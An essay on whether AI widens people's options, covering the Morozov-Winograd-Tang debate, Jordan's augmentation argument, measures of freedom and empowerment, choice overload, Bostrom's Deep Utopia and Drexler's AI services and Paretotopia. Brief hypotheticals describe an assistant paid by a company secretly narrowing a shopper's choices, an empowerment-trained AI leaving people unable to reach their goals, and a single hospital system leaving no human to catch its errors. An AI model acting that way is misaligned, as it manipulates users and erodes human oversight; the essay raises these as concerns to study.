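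Morozov compares himself to a figure in an essay by Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist. In the essay, a Stone Age man out for a stroll sees a stone that would make a good spearhead, though he hadn't planned to make a spear. Morozov calls this open-ended kind of intelligence *ecological reason*. He thinks AI researchers have neglected it since the 1950s, when they worked for armies, companies and government offices that already knew what they wanted. The General Problem Solver, a 1957 program, worked best when the goal and rules were already fixed. He doesn't believe a machine could have ecological reason, because what a person sees in a stone depends on the life that person is leading. But he thinks machines might help people use their own ecological reason.

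ChatGPT helped Morozov build his app, but he is dissatisfied. One of the three services costs $99 a month. Thousands of other learners may have built similar apps, and a company that charges for each query has no reason to help them share the stories they have already generated. Morozov wants public alternatives and thinks only a radical political project could secure them. He points to Chile in the early 1970s, where Salvador Allende's government began a computer system to help workers manage their industries, and to Argentine scientists who used computers to compare different paths a society might take. A coup ended Allende's government, so the Chilean case is weak evidence about how well such a system would have worked.

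Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who turned in the 1980s from imitating intelligence to designing tools for people, replied that Morozov had left out care, since a playful machine cares no more about anyone than an efficient one does. Winograd had once compared AI to a bureaucracy, in which an official may understand a person's problem and still have to follow the rule. He wants systems that support people's concern for each other. He doubted that government control of AI would be an improvement, given what governments are like, and asked what Morozov's radical project would consist of.

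Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, disputes Morozov's history. Officials at the US Defense Department funded early work on the internet and personal computing, and some of them wanted computers to help people collaborate. Then opposition to the Vietnam War led Congress to restrict defence funding to military research, which left computer networks to corporate monopolies. On Tang's account, protest against the military helped cause the narrow pursuit of efficiency that Morozov dislikes. Tang prefers examples such as India's public digital systems, which have brought services and payments to more than 100 million farmers without bank accounts.

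Morozov answered that he wanted people to develop the interests and skills that make more things meaningful to them, which he considered inseparable from care. He did not want playful machines. He was sceptical of India's system because it mainly serves Indian capitalists. His political project was for countries to find their own non-capitalist paths of development, and he said that what to do about the United States was "no easy question." This is still an aim without a plan. Morozov also undervalues what Tang described, because a farmer who can now receive a payment has an option she lacked before, even if Indian businesses also profit.

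### Engineering, economics or politics

Winograd and Jordan both want computers to augment people, but the results depend on which people get the help and whether everyone gets it. Winograd helped design the Coordinator, 1980s office software in which workers labelled their messages as requests, promises or other types. He meant it to help people take their commitments to each other seriously, while critics thought it tightened managers' control. They could both be right, since a record of promises helps colleagues rely on each other and also lets managers see who has broken one. The tools that write freelancers' proposals are intelligence augmentation by Jordan's definition, but they took away the most capable programmers' best way of proving themselves, a kind of loss that designers will miss if they look only at what each user gains.

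Better engineering could have fixed the problem with the ultrasound scans because everyone involved wanted the right answer. It helps much less when someone profits from the fault. In a reply on Boston Review's site, former software engineer Wendy Liu gives the example of a sales bot that presses customers to buy more because the company wants their money. Making the bot smarter would only make it more effective at pressing them.

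Jordan's economics is meant for such conflicts, but his remedies depend on somebody adopting them. In one of his models, a platform sells its users' data and adds random noise to protect their privacy, because otherwise they would go to a more private competitor. Buyers pay less for noisy data, so a platform with no serious competitors would earn more by leaving the noise out, and only a law or a new competitor would give it a reason to add any. Jordan mentions that a government could set the noise level, but his example leaves the choice to the platforms.

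Political remedies can be much smaller than Morozov's. In the forum, the journalist Brian Merchant describes how American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won the right to decide how to use AI in their own writing for the three years of their contract. They didn't need a new algorithm or an end to capitalism to win this, but they did need an unusually powerful union, and many illustrators and copywriters are freelancers who don't have one.

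### How well has Jordan's argument aged?

In 2019 Jordan thought that human-imitative AI was very far off, and that computers would not match people at reasoning abstractly about the real world for the foreseeable future. Much of this has dated badly. Schneier and Sanders report that OpenAI's models went from about 30% on a test of scientific reasoning in November 2022 to 78% about two years later, above the level of experts with PhDs. The mathematics results that OpenAI claimed in 2026 make his forecast look worse still. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), a podcast interview, Jordan accepted that the old AI problem was "in some ways" solved if it is defined as narrowly as the Turing test, which a machine passes if it can pass for a person in conversation.

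In METR's tests, AI was still weak on a task that required judgment, so human-imitative AI is not complete. But it would be reckless to plan as if it were far away.

Jordan still calls artificial general intelligence a PR term and complains that talk of superintelligence demoralises young engineers by suggesting there will be nothing left for them to do. Winograd (2025), in *What's up with AI*, argues that boosters and doomers distract people from present harms such as surveillance and the erosion of trust. Jordan and Winograd may be right about the effects of such talk, but those effects are not evidence about the future abilities of machines. Jordan also predicts that few people will want an AI assistant whispering in their ear and that people will turn it off. The freelancers who took up AI writing tools are a small piece of evidence against this prediction.

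Jordan's claim that intelligence isn't sufficient has lasted better, because it doesn't depend on how capable the machines are. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very accurate overall, but Jordan and his colleagues showed that it can still give confident wrong answers about unusual proteins that scientists have rarely measured. They correct such errors by checking a sample. If a model predicts that 30% of 10,000 proteins have some feature, and laboratory tests on 200 of them chosen at random show that its predictions run 6 percentage points too high, the corrected estimate is 24%. The full method also calculates the estimate's uncertainty.

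A similar check would have exposed the problem with the scans. The British study implied that about 75 of every 1,500 women with spots on their scans would have a baby with Down syndrome. With the invented figures above, the hospital would have found about 10. A more intelligent model could do the subtraction, but only if somebody recorded the outcomes and let the model see them. If the people holding the records would rather hide them, a more intelligent model may just help them do so more effectively.

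### Would general machines get there faster?

The weakest part of Jordan's case is his argument from history. Engineers built chemical factories without an artificial chemist because nobody could make one, so their success doesn't show that an artificial chemist would have been useless.

Jordan's own story can even support the case for human-like machines. A curious outsider with general training found the error by reading an old study and comparing its scanner with the one in the room. Few patients could do that. An AI system that could do it for every patient might have prevented the deaths Jordan feared, years before anyone built a proper medical infrastructure. Brodey's classroom needed a computer that could guess from a child's behaviour that she was bored. Now she can tell a language model so in her own words, although nobody built the model specially for classrooms. Morozov can't write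 code, but companies that he thinks serve the wrong ends provided him with a program fitted to the gaps in his own memory.

A hypothetical example shows when this reply works. Suppose a country needs 1,000 good systems for its clinics, schools and roads, and its engineers can build ten a year. The job will take 100 years. If they first spend 15 years building a general machine that lets them work ten times faster, they will finish in 25. Even a machine that made them a fifth faster would save a year or two. But if three quarters of the work is getting hospitals to share records, deciding who pays, and winning people's consent, and the machine speeds up only the rest, the job will take 92.5 years. Even a much faster machine could not bring the total below 90.

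Nobody knows the real proportions, and they surely differ between systems. AI might also speed up some of the bargaining, but a company that profits from keeping its records private can still refuse even a brilliant proposal. The case for general machines is therefore good where skill is scarce, as it was for Brodey and for Alexander with his architects, but poor where people's interests conflict.

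It is also a case for general capability, which is different from a human-like machine. A hospital could get that capability through bounded services of the kind Drexler describes. One service might compare each test with the study behind it and report any mismatch, and doctors would decide what to do. The hospital could instead let a single system choose the tests, interpret them and arrange the treatment. That system might catch the error with the white spots just as quickly, but if it made a different error, there might be no doctor left whose job was to notice it.

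## How can one tell whether people's options have grown, and are more options better?

A hospital that lets one AI system choose every test, read the results and act on them might offer patients treatments that no doctor would have found, but it might also leave them with nobody to ask for a second opinion. Judging whether those patients have more options than before requires a way to add up the gains and losses, and the simplest is to count the options.

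### Three axioms and two buses

Two economists, Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a rule that ranks any two menus by how much freedom they give the person choosing. They proposed three conditions, or axioms, that the rule should meet:

1. All menus with only one item give the same amount of freedom.
2. A menu with two different items gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
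3. Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them gives more freedom, and neither does removing an item they share.

The first axiom, which van Hees calls "Indifference Between No-choice Situations" in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, rests on the idea that someone with only one option has no choice, however nice the option is. Together, the three axioms imply that a longer menu always gives more freedom and that menus of equal length always give equal freedom, though each axiom sounds harmless on its own.

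Suppose one café sells tea and coffee and another sells soup and cake. By the first axiom, tea alone ties with soup alone. Adding coffee to both preserves the tie, so a menu of tea and coffee ties with one of soup and coffee. Coffee alone also ties with cake alone, so adding soup to both makes a menu of soup and coffee tie with one of soup and cake. The two cafés therefore tie, and the same steps work for longer menus of equal length. By the second axiom, a menu of soup and cake ranks above soup alone. Adding coffee to both preserves that ranking, so a menu of all three ranks above one of soup and coffee. Since menus of equal length tie, any three items rank above any two.

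Measuring freedom by counting options looks absurd when the options are alike. Suppose a town with a train and a red bus replaces the train with a blue bus and a green bus, which run on the same route and schedule as the red one. Residents now have three options instead of two, so by this count they have more freedom, even though they can no longer reach the places that only the train served.

Much of the trouble comes from the third axiom. The train alone ties with the red bus alone. If a blue bus is added to each, the axiom says they still tie, but only the person with the train has gained a real choice. How much an option adds depends on which options are already available. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting "naive," and their proof is useful because it shows that anyone who rejects counting must also reject at least one of the axioms.

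In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) compared counting options with ranking menus by the range their options cover. Meals at $3 and $20 cover a wider range of prices than three sandwiches between $8 and $9. Ranking by range handles the bus example, but a menu could have a wide range because the options at each end are terrible in different ways. If menus were ranked only by their best item, a ruler who gave all his subjects their favourite dish and banned every other dish would count as having taken nothing from them. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys many rankings of menus and other sets. Which one to use depends on what one wants freedom for.

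### What a person can do and be

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options, because a person with three options she finds terrible would then have as much freedom as a person with three she finds excellent. In his *capability approach*, Sen looked at what people can do and be. He called these doings and beings *functionings*. Some are basic, such as eating enough, and others are complicated, such as taking part in the life of a town. A person's *capability* is all the combinations of functionings she could achieve.

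Two people can do or own the same things and still have different options. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but the person fasting could eat, so her capability is larger. A bicycle lets most people get around but does little for someone who can't ride it. A free chatbot gives everyone the same tool, but a person who can't read gets little from its written answers, while a person who lives far from any school may get more from it than a student at a good university.

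Sen weighs functionings by the reasons people have to value them, so a third identical bus adds almost nothing and a train can add a lot. Agreeing on the weights is difficult. Suppose one city scores 8 out of 10 for health and 3 for residents' say in how it is run, while a second city scores 6 for both. The first city ranks higher only if health gets more than 60% of the weight. If residents all put that weight somewhere between 40% and 55%, they can agree that the second city is better without agreeing on an exact figure. Sen was content with such partial rankings, and he thought people should settle the weights by public discussion instead of taking them from a philosopher's list.

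This makes the measure hard to apply to people who have lost their say. If one company or ruler decides what everybody hears, public discussion may produce weights that suit that company or ruler. Sen also warned that people in bad circumstances often learn to want less. A survey that relied on their stated preferences might find them satisfied with their few options and miss the loss.

### Four buttons

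In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that needs no weights. They noted in *Empowerment* that a bacterium has more possibilities when there is sugar around it, a chimpanzee when it has higher rank, and a person when they have more money in the bank. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that a player with more available moves tends to be better off. But counting moves isn't enough, because several moves may have the same result, or one move may have unpredictable results.

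*Empowerment*, in their technical sense, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into what it later senses. In symbols,

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

A is the action, or a series of actions, and S is what the agent senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before the action is known, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, I(A; S), is their *mutual information*. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing actions, including at random, so it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

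In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one result, so H(S|A) is zero and empowerment is the largest possible value of H(S). The uncertainty H(S) is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely. If the agent can reach n distinguishable states, empowerment is therefore log2 n, the number of times one must double 1 to get n, as *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows.

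Suppose a panel has four buttons, and each gives a different drink. Its user has log2 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a computer reroutes the buttons so that two give tea and the other two give water, the user can still press all four, but she has only log2 2 = 1 bit. If instead every button gave one of the four drinks at random, she would have no empowerment, although all four drinks would still appear. The entropy of the drink, H(S), would be 2 bits, but knowing which button she pressed would not reduce it.

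Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which an agent can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. It can take 3,125 different sequences of five actions. On an open floor, these lead to only 61 different squares, which gives an empowerment of about 5.9 bits. At the dead end of a long corridor, they lead to six squares, or about 2.6 bits. The agent can attempt the same actions in both places, but its location at the dead end reduces its empowerment by more than half.

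The result also depends on the number of steps considered, because a loan gives someone more options this week and perhaps fewer for the next ten years. The measure covers only effects that the agent can sense. If someone's vote changed a law in a distant province but they never heard about it, the measure would not count that effect.

### Nine bits of the wrong kind

Counting bits has the same problem as the bus example, because it counts every distinguishable outcome equally, whether or not anyone wants it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a person has three steps to pursue one of four goals. A robot can either let her reach whichever goal she wants or block all four and give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful.

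On the board, she can flip one of seven switches or none at each step. Over three steps, that gives her 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot helps her, she can reach any of four goals at any of three steps, or reach none, which gives her 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. So she has far more empowerment when she can't get anything she wants. Some researchers have proposed training AI to raise human empowerment, and an AI trained this way could raise people's empowerment while leaving them unable to get what they want.

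They compare empowerment with a measure that Heitzig and a colleague developed earlier. It is based on how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list if she tried. One raises each probability to a chosen power, adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. With the robot's help, she is certain to achieve any of the four goals she tries for, so the total is 4 and the score is 2 bits. With the switchboard, the total is zero, the worst possible case. In the original version, the power must be greater than 1 so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble. If the power is 2, one certain goal adds 1 to the total, while two goals with even odds together add only a half.

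This comes closer to Sen's question, but it treats all the goals on the list as equally important. One could still raise the score by splitting "travel by bus" into a separate goal for each colour of bus. The choice of what to sense can distort *empowerment* in the same way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a mathematical "sensor" that selects the parts of the future an agent seeks to control. A sensor that registered only the four goals would correctly give the switchboard zero bits, but someone has to know the goals to build it.

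The measures can disagree even without such a trap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. Their figures imply that empowerment and a score based on success in reaching goals ranked a pair of situations the same way about four times in five. That is good enough for a rough comparison, but not for choosing the best situation. These tiny worlds had no useless switches, so agreement in real life could be much worse.

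### Ten people on holiday

The measures so far apply to one person. Suppose ten people share a menu of five holidays, while ten others each have their own menu of three, with no holiday on more than one menu. Each person in the first group has more options and more empowerment, about 2.3 bits compared with 1.6. But the first group has only five different holidays available to it, while the second has 30. If each person takes one holiday, the first group will take at most five different holidays, while the second will always take ten.

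Which group has more collective options depends on whether it matters who goes where. If it does, the people with the shared menu have 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible arrangements, and the people with separate menus have 3^10, or about 59,000. If only the number of people taking each holiday matters, the shared menu allows just 1,001 arrangements, while the separate menus still allow about 59,000. The travellers probably care who goes where, but a historian who wants to know how many ways of life a society contains does not.

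Variety can also benefit people who never notice it. Ten farmers who choose from the same five kinds of seed are more likely to lose everything to one disease than ten who plant different kinds, and they have fewer experiments to learn from. An AI adviser that made the same five excellent suggestions to every farmer could give each of them more options while reducing the variety across the group. Researchers have looked for this pattern in work done with current AI systems.

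People may also ignore the variety they have. Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) propose ranking groups by the diversity of what people choose. A choice counts as more distinctive when fewer people make it. If nine people go to the beach and one goes to the mountains, the mountain trip is the most distinctive choice. This method can show that people choose alike, which a list of their options would not show, but it can't show whether an adviser steered nine people to the beach or they all like swimming.

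### The option that changes the others

Even a perfect measure would leave open whether more options make people better off. The usual argument is short, and Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of course notes, sets it out. Nobody has to take a new option. If she doesn't want it, she is no worse off, and if she does want it, she is better off. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin attacked this argument in his 1982 essay *Is More Choice Better than Less?*

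Deciding takes time and effort, but Dworkin's more interesting point is that a new option can make people responsible for something they couldn't choose before. The notes from Pomona College discuss his example of prenatal testing. Once doctors could detect conditions such as Down syndrome before birth, and the law allowed abortion, having a child with such a condition became more a matter of choice. Before that, nobody could hold the parents responsible for it. Afterwards, relatives could ask why the parents had not taken the test, and an insurer could ask why it should pay for the child's care. Parents who refuse the test can still be held responsible, because refusing is also a choice.

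The usual argument fails here because it assumes that a new option leaves the old ones unchanged. Parents can still have the child, but they can no longer do so without seeming to have chosen it. They lost that possibility because of how other people react, much as the able freelancers lost their signal because of the letters others sent.

A defender of choice can answer that the relatives and the insurer are at fault, and that one can often remove the harm and keep the option. A law could stop insurers from penalising parents, while banning the test would take information away from parents who want it. This is a good answer where a law would work, as it might for insurers, but no law can stop relatives from disapproving. Dworkin claimed only that more choice is not always better, and one sound example is enough to show that. It would take much more to show that people would usually be better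 off with less choice.

### Winning by giving something up

The economist Thomas Schelling found cases in which people gain by deliberately giving up an option. In one, from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would sell it for anything above $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying it for $18,000 would now cost him $23,000 in all, so he would refuse. If the seller knows about the bet, she must accept about $16,000 or lose the sale.

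The buyer gained by making it too expensive for himself to pay a higher price. But he could also make a binding bet and prove it to the seller, which most people in his position can't do. Seen this way, he gained because he had more options. His gain came entirely from the seller's loss, however, and if she had made an opposite bet first, there might have been no sale.

This reply works less well for Schelling's example of the secret ballot. A politician has little reason to bribe or threaten a voter who can't prove how she voted. An optional secret ballot wouldn't protect her, since the politician could demand that she vote in public, so everybody has to lose the option of proving their vote. Removing that option from each voter allows the voters together to hold an honest election.

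So a rule that takes an option from each person can let the group achieve more. The earlier agreement between two AI companies, which deterred both from releasing early, works the same way. But taking away options is dangerous when somebody else decides which ones. Voters benefit from a rule that they could debate and repeal. A ruler who banned opposition parties could also claim to be saving people from harmful competition, and they would have no way to test his claim.

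### Fifty jackets

Psychologists have studied a simpler worry, called *choice overload*, that people with many options choose badly, regret their choices or give up. In a well-known experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, a shop offered tastings of either six jams or 24. About 30% of the shoppers who stopped at the table with six bought a jar, compared with 3% at the table with 24.

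Later experiments have not shown such a consistent effect. A meta-analysis combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was virtually zero, though results varied considerably. Without the comparisons that critics might dispute, the average was 0.07 standard deviations. In a narrower selection of 37 comparisons, it was 0.14, with a margin of error that still included zero. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.14 means that a random person choosing from the smaller menu would be more satisfied than a random person choosing from the larger one about 54% of the time.

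An average effect of zero is compatible with harm to some people and benefits to others. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) found a significant overall effect after accounting for the conditions that make overload more likely. These include a hard task, options that are difficult to compare, and shoppers who don't know what they like or who have to buy something now. Large menus seem to hurt under those conditions, but the evidence doesn't show that they hurt in general. Most of it also concerns shopping and what people feel soon afterwards, so it is a poor guide to whether people would be happier choosing among fewer careers or places to live.

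To see why the conditions matter, suppose a woman is looking for a jacket. Each jacket is worth between $0 and $100 to her, with every value equally likely, and looking at one takes $2 worth of her time. The best of n jackets is worth 100n/(n + 1) dollars on average. If she looks at six, the best is worth about $86, and she comes out about $74 ahead. If she feels she must look at all 50 in the shop, the best is worth about $98, but looking takes $100 worth of her time. The extra 44 jackets hurt her only if she can't stop looking, and sorting the jackets by size and style would help her more than removing 44 of them.

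An AI assistant could look through the options for her, taking almost none of her time. That would largely remove the problem of too many options, but she would depend on the assistant's honesty. If a jacket company paid for the assistant, it might show her only six of a shop's 50 jackets, and she might never learn how it chose them.

### When little needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a different worry about abundance. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, until human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose, and asks what the point of human existence would then be. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this scenario with older, "shallow" utopias, where sickness and scarcity remain but people deal with them better.

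The loss of jobs is only the first part of the problem. A person without a job could still exercise to keep fit, study to understand the world, or put effort into raising her children. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) describes what Bostrom calls a "post-instrumental" world, in which AI could do almost anything better than she could, including the work of improving herself. Tiny machines in her body could keep her fit, so she could still go running but would no longer need to.

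She might have more options than anyone alive today by all three measures, but she has lost the option of being needed. Being needed depended on what others couldn't do, as a freelancer's signal did, and giving her more options won't restore it.

In his review, the writer Calum Chace doubts that a fully solved world will ever arrive, because every problem people have solved so far has revealed new ones. He expects things to keep getting a little better instead. He may be right that new problems will keep appearing, but this doesn't answer Bostrom, since AI might solve those better than people too, and nobody might need people to solve them.

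A better reply is that much of what people value never depended on being needed in this way. Chess players kept playing after computers could beat all of them. Somebody who promised to visit a friend in hospital can't keep the promise by sending a better conversationalist. Friends could also set each other challenges that rule out help, as climbers walk up a mountain that has a road to the top. In a solved world, people would have more time for all of this.

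How much this would satisfy people is hard to know in advance. One reviewer cited in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that Bostrom runs out of time on page 427 without answering his main question. Retired people and the idle rich give some evidence that people can live well without being needed at work, but most of them still have family or friends who rely on them for something.

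Refusing help is also harder when someone else suffers for it. A climber who takes the path instead of the road tires only himself, but a father who insists on teaching his daughter mathematics when an AI tutor would teach her far better keeps his sense of purpose while she learns much less.

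## Why might superintelligent AI make more things feasible for people?

Bostrom's account of a solved world assumes that people have already done the hardest part, which is building superintelligence safely and using it well. Eric Drexler has written for more than a decade about how they might get there. He thinks people can direct intelligence as they direct other resources, and that many limited AI services could together do superintelligent work. These services would help people design and build far more than they can now. Rivals would then have so much to gain from peace that fighting over shares would look foolish, and better ways of checking on each other would let them make agreements they can't make today.

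The early steps of this argument are about engineering and the later ones are about people. The later ones are shakier.

### A translator with no plans

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses translation to show how a system could be brilliant without having ambitions. A translation service takes a text in one language, returns it in another, and is then finished. To do this superbly, it might need more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has. But if its developers train it to translate well using little computing time, it will apply that knowledge only to the translation, because doing anything else would waste computing time.

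Developers select AI models for how well they do tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for survival. People expect a very intelligent system to want things because every intelligent animal they know evolved that way. Developers can also separate learning from working, as *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out. A person learns and works with the same brain, but a company can train a model, freeze it, and put thousands of unchanging copies to work.

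In Drexler's model, general ability comes from AI services that develop other services, since a service built for one task, such as translation, can't do an unrelated one, such as designing an aircraft. Suppose a historian needs a program that reads damaged land records in a script few people know. One service works out what she is asking for, others propose and build a program, and another tests it and watches for errors once she starts using it. Drexler calls the whole collection *comprehensive AI services*. It could develop a service for any job that a single general mind could learn.

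AI research is also made up of tasks that people do. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too, and each one it automates speeds up work on the rest. By 2019, programs were already searching for better neural network designs, although people still had to tell them where to search. On this account, AI could improve very quickly without any single system rewriting itself.

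Large projects would run much like the bridge in the earlier example, except that specialised services would also carry out the chosen plan, with fixed budgets and deadlines. Drexler bases this on how people already organise such work. For example, people have sent spacecraft to the Moon even though no one person understands a whole spacecraft. Critics have replied that people might not be able to keep steering such systems. Even if they could, that alone would not show that the systems would let people do more.

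### From a design to a working pump

A town with a perfect design for a water plant still needs pumps, pipes, and people to install and repair them before it has clean water. Drexler calls the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems at scale *implementation capacity*, and he expects AI to speed up every stage. In *Rethinking Our Options*, for example, he describes how better robots attract more buyers, which lowers the robots' cost and produces more data for training the next ones.

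One slow stage can hold up a whole project, but Drexler argues that people can often go around the obstacle. In the earlier example of a country that needs 1,000 good systems, three quarters of the work was bargaining over records, money and consent, so even a very capable AI could not save much time if it had to wait for those agreements. If the hospitals won't share their records, though, somebody could open a new clinic that keeps good records from its first day. This works when the newcomer doesn't need anything from the people in the way. The new clinic still couldn't recreate a patient's last twenty years of scans or open without a licence.

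He makes a stronger case for software. AI could write a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. A separate checker could confirm the proof, so the user would not have to trust the AI, though the proof would not show that the specification was a good one. Such proofs could make software far more secure, which matters for the treaties he has in mind.

### A century in ten years

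In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse try to estimate how quickly AI could expand what people can do. They write that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable copies each year. If AI ever does as much research as all human researchers combined, and the trends continue, total research effort will start to grow much faster than it ever has.

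Progress grows more slowly than research effort because researchers make the easy discoveries first and duplicate each other's work when many of them work at once. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century's worth of progress at the recent pace. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario assumes that AI does not speed up its own development and that companies can't make their training runs any larger. Research effort in that scenario still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which is a thousand times the 10,000-fold growth required.

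The margin is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter, but it does matter whether thinking can replace laboratory work. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a further million-fold increase in thinking won't shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance much faster and raise the average, and that AI could design much better experiments and later use robots to run them. The first point supports their prediction about average progress, but it is weak evidence of what any particular person would gain, since a man with dementia may get no benefit from a century of mathematical progress in ten years.

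They expect slower progress in drug development than in mathematics. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was more hopeful about medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicting that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. Nobody can test either forecast until AI can do most of a researcher's job, and according to OpenAI's figures, it could not do that in October 2026.

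An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes about 19 times larger in a century, and takes about 234 years to reach the thousandfold growth that Drexler has in mind. To get there in a decade, it would have to double every year, which would require machines that build more machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen once robots can mine materials, assemble other robots and build power stations with little human labour. They think there is enough energy, since the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times what people use now. But they also describe today's general-purpose robots as very clumsy.

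This physical step has had less attention than the research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's expectation that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. The essay urges people to think harder about what it takes to build them. Even with a finished design, making the spacecraft would require a factory, which would need steel, land and several smaller factories that don't exist yet.

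### Half of everything or nine tenths

Drexler's argument for sharing the growth, if it comes, starts with two parties who each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and one takes 90%, the other still has 200 times what it had. Economists call a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off a *Pareto improvement*. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) calls the range of outcomes in which everybody gains enormously "Paretotopia". As an example, Drexler said that billionaires could build starships, while the world's poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft.

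This shows that the loser could live well after an outrageous grab, but peace depends on whether the other party wants to make the grab, which depends on how much it values additional resources. Drexler assumed, for illustration, that the value, or *utility*, of resources follows the logarithm of their amount, so each doubling adds the same value. The calculations below are illustrative and are not Drexler's.

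Before the growth, a party that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 of a unit gains ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = ln 1.8, or about 0.588. After the growth, going from 500 to 900 units gains it ln 900 − ln 500, which is also ln 1.8, so the thousandfold growth has not made seizing the extra share any less attractive.

A fight could now destroy much more. Growing from 0.5 to 500 is worth ln 1,000, or about 6.9, nearly twelve times the 0.588 gain from seizing. If one party is sure to win a war but the war might wipe out the growth, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of wiping it out is below 0.588/6.908, or about 8.5%. If a war could not harm the growth, abundance would give that party no reason to hold back.

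Other ways of valuing resources lead to very different answers. If the utility of x resources is −1/x, it approaches a ceiling as x grows, so a party that already has plenty gains almost nothing from having more. If a party cares only about its share of the total, growth in the total is worth nothing to it.

| How a party values its resources (x) | Gain from seizing 90% before the growth | Gain from seizing 90% after the growth | Highest risk to the growth that a sure winner would accept |
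|---|---|---|---|
| ln x | 0.588 | 0.588 | about 8.5% |
| −1/x | 0.889 | 0.000889 | about 0.08% |
| Share of the total | 0.4 | 0.4 | any risk |

Most people probably want only a limited amount of food and medicine. But they value some things by rank, such as the best view in a city or the leadership of a country. Military strength is also relative, so giving both sides a thousand times as many missiles makes neither side safer. Drexler accepts that abundance doesn't provide security. He suggests that everyone could keep their relative position while growing richer, which would satisfy people who want to keep their rank but not those who want to rise.

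*Framework for a Hypercapable World* notes in a footnote that the argument applies to a single large move, not to a series of small steps. If the growth came as ten doublings and each party looked only one doubling ahead, a sure winner with logarithmic utility would accept a risk of up to 85% of losing the next doubling. So leaders have to foresee the whole change and believe in it. Drexler said in 2018 that serious policy discussion had no room for such a prospect. He wanted analysts and informal diplomats to work out plans in advance, so that leaders would have them ready when events discredited the old assumptions.

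The argument also applies only to people who could spoil the growth by fighting. Drexler wants policies that would suit the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. The first three could start a ruinous conflict if left out, but the rural poor mostly could not. They may have even less influence if AI replaces their work, and would have to rely on laws, votes or generosity. Generosity would at least take only a small share of output, because 1% of an output a thousand times larger would be ten times what the world produces today.

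### A promise that somebody can check

Drexler concedes in *Rethinking Our Options* that competition narrows people's choices in the near term, even though AI may widen what they can eventually achieve. Two rivals can both prefer peace and still arm themselves because each fears the other. The two AI companies that released their systems early were in the same position, and they escaped it only by signing an enforceable agreement.

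According to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, no government can be confident of winning, because even experts disagree about what current AI systems can do and some of the research is secret. If the winner gets 90% of the total and the loser 10%, a party that already has half and has logarithmic utility should fight only if its chance of winning is above 73%. Growth in the total doesn't change that figure, so doubt about winning can restrain rivals even where abundance doesn't. But a government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is may also be frightened into speeding up.

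Better checking would reduce the fear. Suppose two countries agree to own no more than 10,000 armed drones each, but neither will let foreign inspectors into its factories. They could build an AI inspector together, let it read each factory's records for one day, and allow it to report only whether the number was over the limit. Drexler calls this approach *structured transparency*. His tools for it include automatic redaction, limits on what an inspector may ask, and permissions that several parties must grant together. Proofs about how the software behaves would help each country trust that the inspector wasn't sending home anything else. The inspector would still miss a factory that nobody had told it about.

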